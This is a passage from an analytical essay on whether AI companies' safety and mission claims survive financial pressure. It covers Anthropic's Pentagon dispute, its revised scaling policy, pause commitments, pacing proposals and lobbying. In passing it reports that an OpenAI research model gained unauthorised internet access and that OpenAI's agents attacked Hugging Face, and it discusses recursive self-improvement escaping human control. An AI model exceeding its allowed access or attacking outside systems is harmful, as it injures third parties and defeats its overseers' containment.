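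Anthropic's business did well afterwards, and the government's lawyers cited its rising valuation as a sign that it had not been harmed. Lin replied that she had suspended the measures before they could do their full damage. Revenue was growing so fast for other reasons, such as better models, that the figures can't show whether the refusal helped or hurt.

When Anthropic refused, it could probably expect to lose money overall. Losing its chip supplier could have destroyed the company, and nobody could have counted on millions of new subscribers in February. But the expected net loss was much smaller than the billions Anthropic described in court.

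### Benefiting humanity by arming one country

All three companies serve the military of one country while claiming to benefit everyone. They defend this by appealing to democracy. Amodei writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies, and OpenAI says it wants the people defending the United States to have the best tools. The underlying argument is that AI will determine which countries are strongest, that dictatorships will build it whatever anyone else does, and that people everywhere will be less free if dictatorships get ahead. On this view, keeping democracies ahead benefits humanity, including people who live under dictatorships.

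Niebuhr would not have dismissed this argument, since he gave up pacifism in the 1930s and supported the war against Nazi Germany. But he also described how nations present their wars as defending civilisation, and the companies have adopted that claim in working for the Pentagon. The argument assumes that the United States will use its power well, which is partly at odds with Amodei's limit on surveillance. It also equates American strength with the strength of democracies in general, although citizens of other democracies cannot vote in US elections.

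Critics can ask whom the two limits protect. Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans, but it supports lawful foreign intelligence work. One LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic thinks mass surveillance of everyone else is acceptable. Another replied that a government can do more harm to people on its own territory, where it can enforce its will. That is a good reason to worry most about domestic surveillance, but it does little to reassure people in countries where American forces operate. Google's 2018 limit referred to international norms, so it covered foreigners, at least in principle.

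Anthropic's other limit, on autonomous weapons, may be temporary. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* objects to these weapons because current models are not reliable enough. Amodei thinks autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. Google's 2018 promise not to build weapons did not depend on how well they worked. So although people admired Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon in 2026, its objection to weapons was weaker than the one Google had published eight years earlier.

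Amodei says that Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the Pentagon agreement was worth, but the sacrifice was for American security, and it benefits humanity only if the argument from democracy is correct. After the designation, he wrote that Anthropic and the department shared a commitment to national security, and that "all our future decisions will flow from that shared premise". Taken literally, this puts one country's security ahead of a mission to benefit everyone. He was trying to calm a dispute that threatened his company, so it may be unfair to read him so literally.

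A defender of working with the Pentagon could reasonably argue that humanity has no army of its own to supply, and that if careful companies refuse all military work, less careful ones will do it. But the companies would still be claiming to serve everyone while taking the United States' side on everyone's behalf.

### Giving up money and keeping control

Anthropic's refusal is probably an exception to Lévesque's finding that AI companies put their financial interest first. A company that cared only about money would more likely have accepted the clause, as its competitors did, and relied on the department to obey the law. Amodei had also given similar reasons in private emails before the dispute became front-page news, which is evidence against deliberate deception.

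Self-deception and pride are harder to rule out. Niebuhr knew that groups will make large sacrifices for prestige, and a person who sacrifices a lot for a principle can also take pride in doing so. Amodei's leaked memo praised Anthropic for having "held our red lines with integrity".

Anthropic gave up money but kept some control over how others use its technology, and Niebuhr expected powerful groups to make that choice. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. He exaggerated, since Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits and had offered to leave. Giving in would also have handed the decision to the Pentagon, a far more powerful group that also claims to act for everyone it governs. Anthropic could better show its attitude to control by supporting a law that let Congress and the courts set the limits, and by obeying it even where it was looser than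 the company's own rules.

The refusal also involved uses that Anthropic was not selling. By its own account, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission. Its main business is building more powerful models, and doing that carefully could require it to slow down while competitors catch up. Anthropic loosened its safety policy in the same week that it refused Hegseth's terms.

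## Promises and proposals to slow AI development

Until it loosened its safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and to stay paused until the safeguards caught up. An AI company that pauses loses sales and perhaps its lead, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Slowing down is therefore the clearest case these companies face of a conflict between their own interests and humanity's.

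### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how much damage they could do and set safeguards for each level. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added protections against theft and misuse to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original rule, under which Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

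Anthropic dropped this rule in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. It turned some of these, such as a very high standard of security against hackers, into recommendations for the industry, but it did not weaken any safeguard already in place. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) lists what Anthropic promised in exchange, including safety roadmaps and a risk report every three to six months.

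Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition is narrow because, when two companies are roughly level, each can sincerely believe the other is ahead, and then neither has to delay. OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a rival has a similar gap.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were moving so fast. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Both complaints are fair, but Anthropic also had competitors and no regulator in 2023. The revenue it could lose by keeping the promise had changed much more, from very little in 2023 to billions by February 2026.

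Anthropic could reply that it had hoped other companies would copy the policy. To some extent they did, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar frameworks within a year. But by 2025 both had reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others did not adopt comparable ones. Anthropic's revision lowered its commitments to roughly the level of its rivals'.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

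Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider gave a personal defence, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The insider conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later undo, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

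One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and that he should hold it accountable. In Pettit's terms, the written policy let Anthropic excuse itself by saying it had changed its mind, but its employees gave up that excuse when they said the policy was binding. They probably believed what they said. Niebuhr thought that ordinary members of a group mostly believe its claims, and these employees seem to have trusted the policy more than its wording justified.

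Anthropic (2026) announced the revision openly and explained it, which Google had only partly done when it withdrew its weapons pledge. But Anthropic can still rewrite the policy alone, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

### The threshold and the understated report

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a stronger one until people can no longer follow or control the process. On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its stock market filing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

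METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

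This is more serious than it would have been in 2025, because Anthropic had offered its risk reports as part of the replacement for the pause. The error may have been innocent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates the acceleration to roughly that summer, so the August report may have relied on figures that were already out of date. A company determined to hide the speed-up would also probably not have let METR in. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check how large the error was.

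### Pauses that companies actually took

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it paused all training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

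Pausing probably did hurt OpenAI, since idle chips are expensive and competitors kept training. But OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and a second attack would have been a disaster for the company as well as the victims. Both pauses were short and look like a competent company's response to a containment failure, which a cynical company might also have made.

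Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, putting off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Dario Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

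Anthropic's delay didn't follow an incident, so each day of it is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than a day of OpenAI's pauses. However, OpenAI halted work that was under way, while Anthropic postponed a start, and outsiders don't know whether Anthropic would have been ready to begin in November anyway. A company that holds back a release loses sales, but this doesn't by itself slow recursive self-improvement, because the company can keep using the model for its own research.

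Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after completing its share sale, so it could afford to wait. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45. Other news may have moved the price, and the company could not have counted on the rise. But if investors do reward caution, Anthropic's interests overlap with the public's more than most critics assume, and the delay is weaker evidence that the company will accept losses for its mission.

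### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July, staff of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,134 people signed. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that it could be slowed later. The letter is not binding, and the signatories did not have to give up salary or shares in the meantime.

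Amodei adopted the letter's phrase in September for a plan with three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. The third was an understanding with authoritarian countries. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, a company loses nothing commercially by supporting the plan, which may be why Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

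*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier AI companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards had fallen behind. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

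Anthropic has adopted the wait on its own, but for only 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the company may lengthen it, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

The amount of research a company loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much better that model is, because the company can keep using the old one. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. Waiting 14 days would lose 2.8 days of work at the old pace, and waiting 75 days would lose 15. If the new model would double the pace of research, the losses would rise to 14 and 75 days. A 14-day wait therefore loses little research for ordinary improvements and much more for the kind of jump that Amodei is worried about, which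 is a point in favour of the design.

### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman instead suggest that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. As Constantin points out, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

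Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would agree not to let their models' perplexity go below some figure until they could monitor the models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model assigns a probability *p* to each word or part of a word in a test document, based on the text before it. The loss *L* is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is e to the power *L*. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among 7.4 equally likely options. A loss of 1.8 gives a perplexity of about 6.0.

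Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though he knew they would show competitors where it stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, credited OpenAI with making a real sacrifice and quoted another observer who thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic published its figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and offered to work on shared measures.

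Kaplan also objected that perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the finished model capable. Kaplan added that companies could game it and that a cap would push them to do more reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some independent support. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have still improved over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best models. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

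A cap would do least harm to whichever company is best at the later stages of training. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI proposed this measure, or Anthropic criticised it, for that reason, because neither company has released enough information.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What its supporters have done alone | Who might lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody | Signed it | Companies that automate research fastest, if governments act on it |
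| Amodei's plan | Frontier AI companies, by law | Outside evaluators, a 14-day wait, a six-week delay | Smaller companies through paperwork, the leader through the wait |
| OpenAI's limits | Companies that agree to them | Published its perplexity, but set no limit | Companies weakest at the later stages of training |
| Kaplan's reply | Nobody yet | Published Anthropic's figures | Unclear until companies choose a measure |

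### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that govern it and uses them to protect itself. Sacks had made much the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, long before Amodei proposed any slowdown.

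Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives a version of this complaint that doesn't depend on Sacks's politics. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a slowdown benefits the leader if it keeps the others from catching up. Fixed costs also favor the leader. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, that is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but 10% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual sales. Lawmakers can avoid most of this disadvantage by exempting smaller companies, as California did for the strictest duties in its 2025 AI safety law. Amodei also supports keeping advanced chips out of China, which burdens foreign rivals, who have no vote on the matter.

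Some of Amodei's plan is hard to explain as capture. A company that wanted protection would ask Congress to cancel stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits if it followed the federal rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him rejecting both. In June, Anthropic had also proposed a system for assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The waiting period would probably hurt Anthropic at least as much as its competitors, because Anthropic's models were doing so much of the company's research, according to METR.

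The charge is stronger against a policy proposal that OpenAI published that month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the part about overriding state laws far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors its regime would need to work. OpenAI could say that governments should settle those details, but the part it specified more fully would relieve it of obligations.

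Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people disagree about pacing partly because nobody has defined it precisely. This lets opponents attack things that supporters of pacing don't want, and lets supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring.

### Whether one company should slow down alone

In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks the threat of lawsuits should discipline AI companies, and that they shouldn't need government approval for their models. His advice to slow down is a good test of sincerity but a poor safety policy, because one company slowing down doesn't stop its competitors from continuing. Sacks also thinks that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure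 their tech is safe*), so he may not have expected anyone to take the advice.

The companies usually reply that if one of them paused, it would only let someone worse take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that society needs.

This argument depends on how much risk Anthropic adds by making everyone hurry. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if a careful company leads and 10% if a careless one does. Suppose also that the chance of a careful company leading is 60% if Anthropic keeps going and 30% if it pauses. The overall risk is then 7% if Anthropic keeps going and 8.5% if it pauses, so it should keep going. But Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's acceleration of the field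 adds two percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the risk if it keeps going is 9%, and it should pause.

Both sets of figures are plausible, and Anthropic's leaders, who have to choose between them, own a great deal of its stock. Niebuhr expected people in that situation to find the convenient answer convincing, though this doesn't make their estimate wrong. The danger of losing the lead is also a reason against long pauses only, because a company with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead.

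### Lobbying and campaign money

Outsiders can also check what companies want from the government by looking at their political spending. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Federal Election Commission filings show that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was another major donor. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

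The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Brockman told Wired that his political giving served OpenAI's mission. He acted as an individual, and OpenAI shouldn't automatically get the blame. But he is its president, and in November 2026 he put his name to the proposal for limits on superintelligence. Someone can consistently want strict national limits and oppose differing state laws, but it is harder to reconcile strict limits with paying to defeat one of the few politicians who had passed a safety law.

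In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards and is linked to a super PAC that supported Bores. Nonprofits of this kind generally don't have to name their donors in federal election filings, so the public knows about the gift mainly because Anthropic announced it. The gift fits the company's public position. It also fits its interests, since a law that requires testing and risk reports costs little to a company that already does both.

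OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Alphabet spent several times as much. Companies have to list the bills they discussed with officials but not what they asked for, so their letters on particular bills are better evidence of their positions. In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but only after lawmakers had made some of the changes it wanted, including weaker powers to penalise a company before any harm occurred. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European rules.

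Anthropic's record is more consistent with its public statements than OpenAI's, though it has also worked to soften a law that would have bound it. This spending does not show what either company would do about a law that would slow it down, because Congress has not yet come close to passing one.

### Acts that would separate the readings

That may change in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, and a serious bill would give the companies something definite to support or resist. Deceivers would praise the bill while their lobbyists asked for exemptions. Self-deceived leaders would think their own company was too careful to need it. Leaders afraid of their rivals would ask for the longest wait that applied to every company. These three groups would be much easier to tell apart if the companies' lobbying requests were published.

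Anthropic faces a decision sooner, because Amodei has said it will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. Starting on time would show little about whether the company's aim is sincere, since the safeguards may be ready. A second delay while OpenAI was training a stronger model would be strong evidence that it is, and even stronger if Anthropic waited despite a fall in its shares. If caution benefits the company, it could also lengthen its 14-day wait to 60 days without a law requiring it, and its leaders would have no reason to regret doing so.

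OpenAI could choose a perplexity threshold now, name an outside body to decide whether its safeguards were good enough to go further, and stop when its models reached the threshold, even if Google and Anthropic did not stop. It would give up control as well as money. A company that only liked the idea of limits would keep discussing where to set the first one until its models had passed it.
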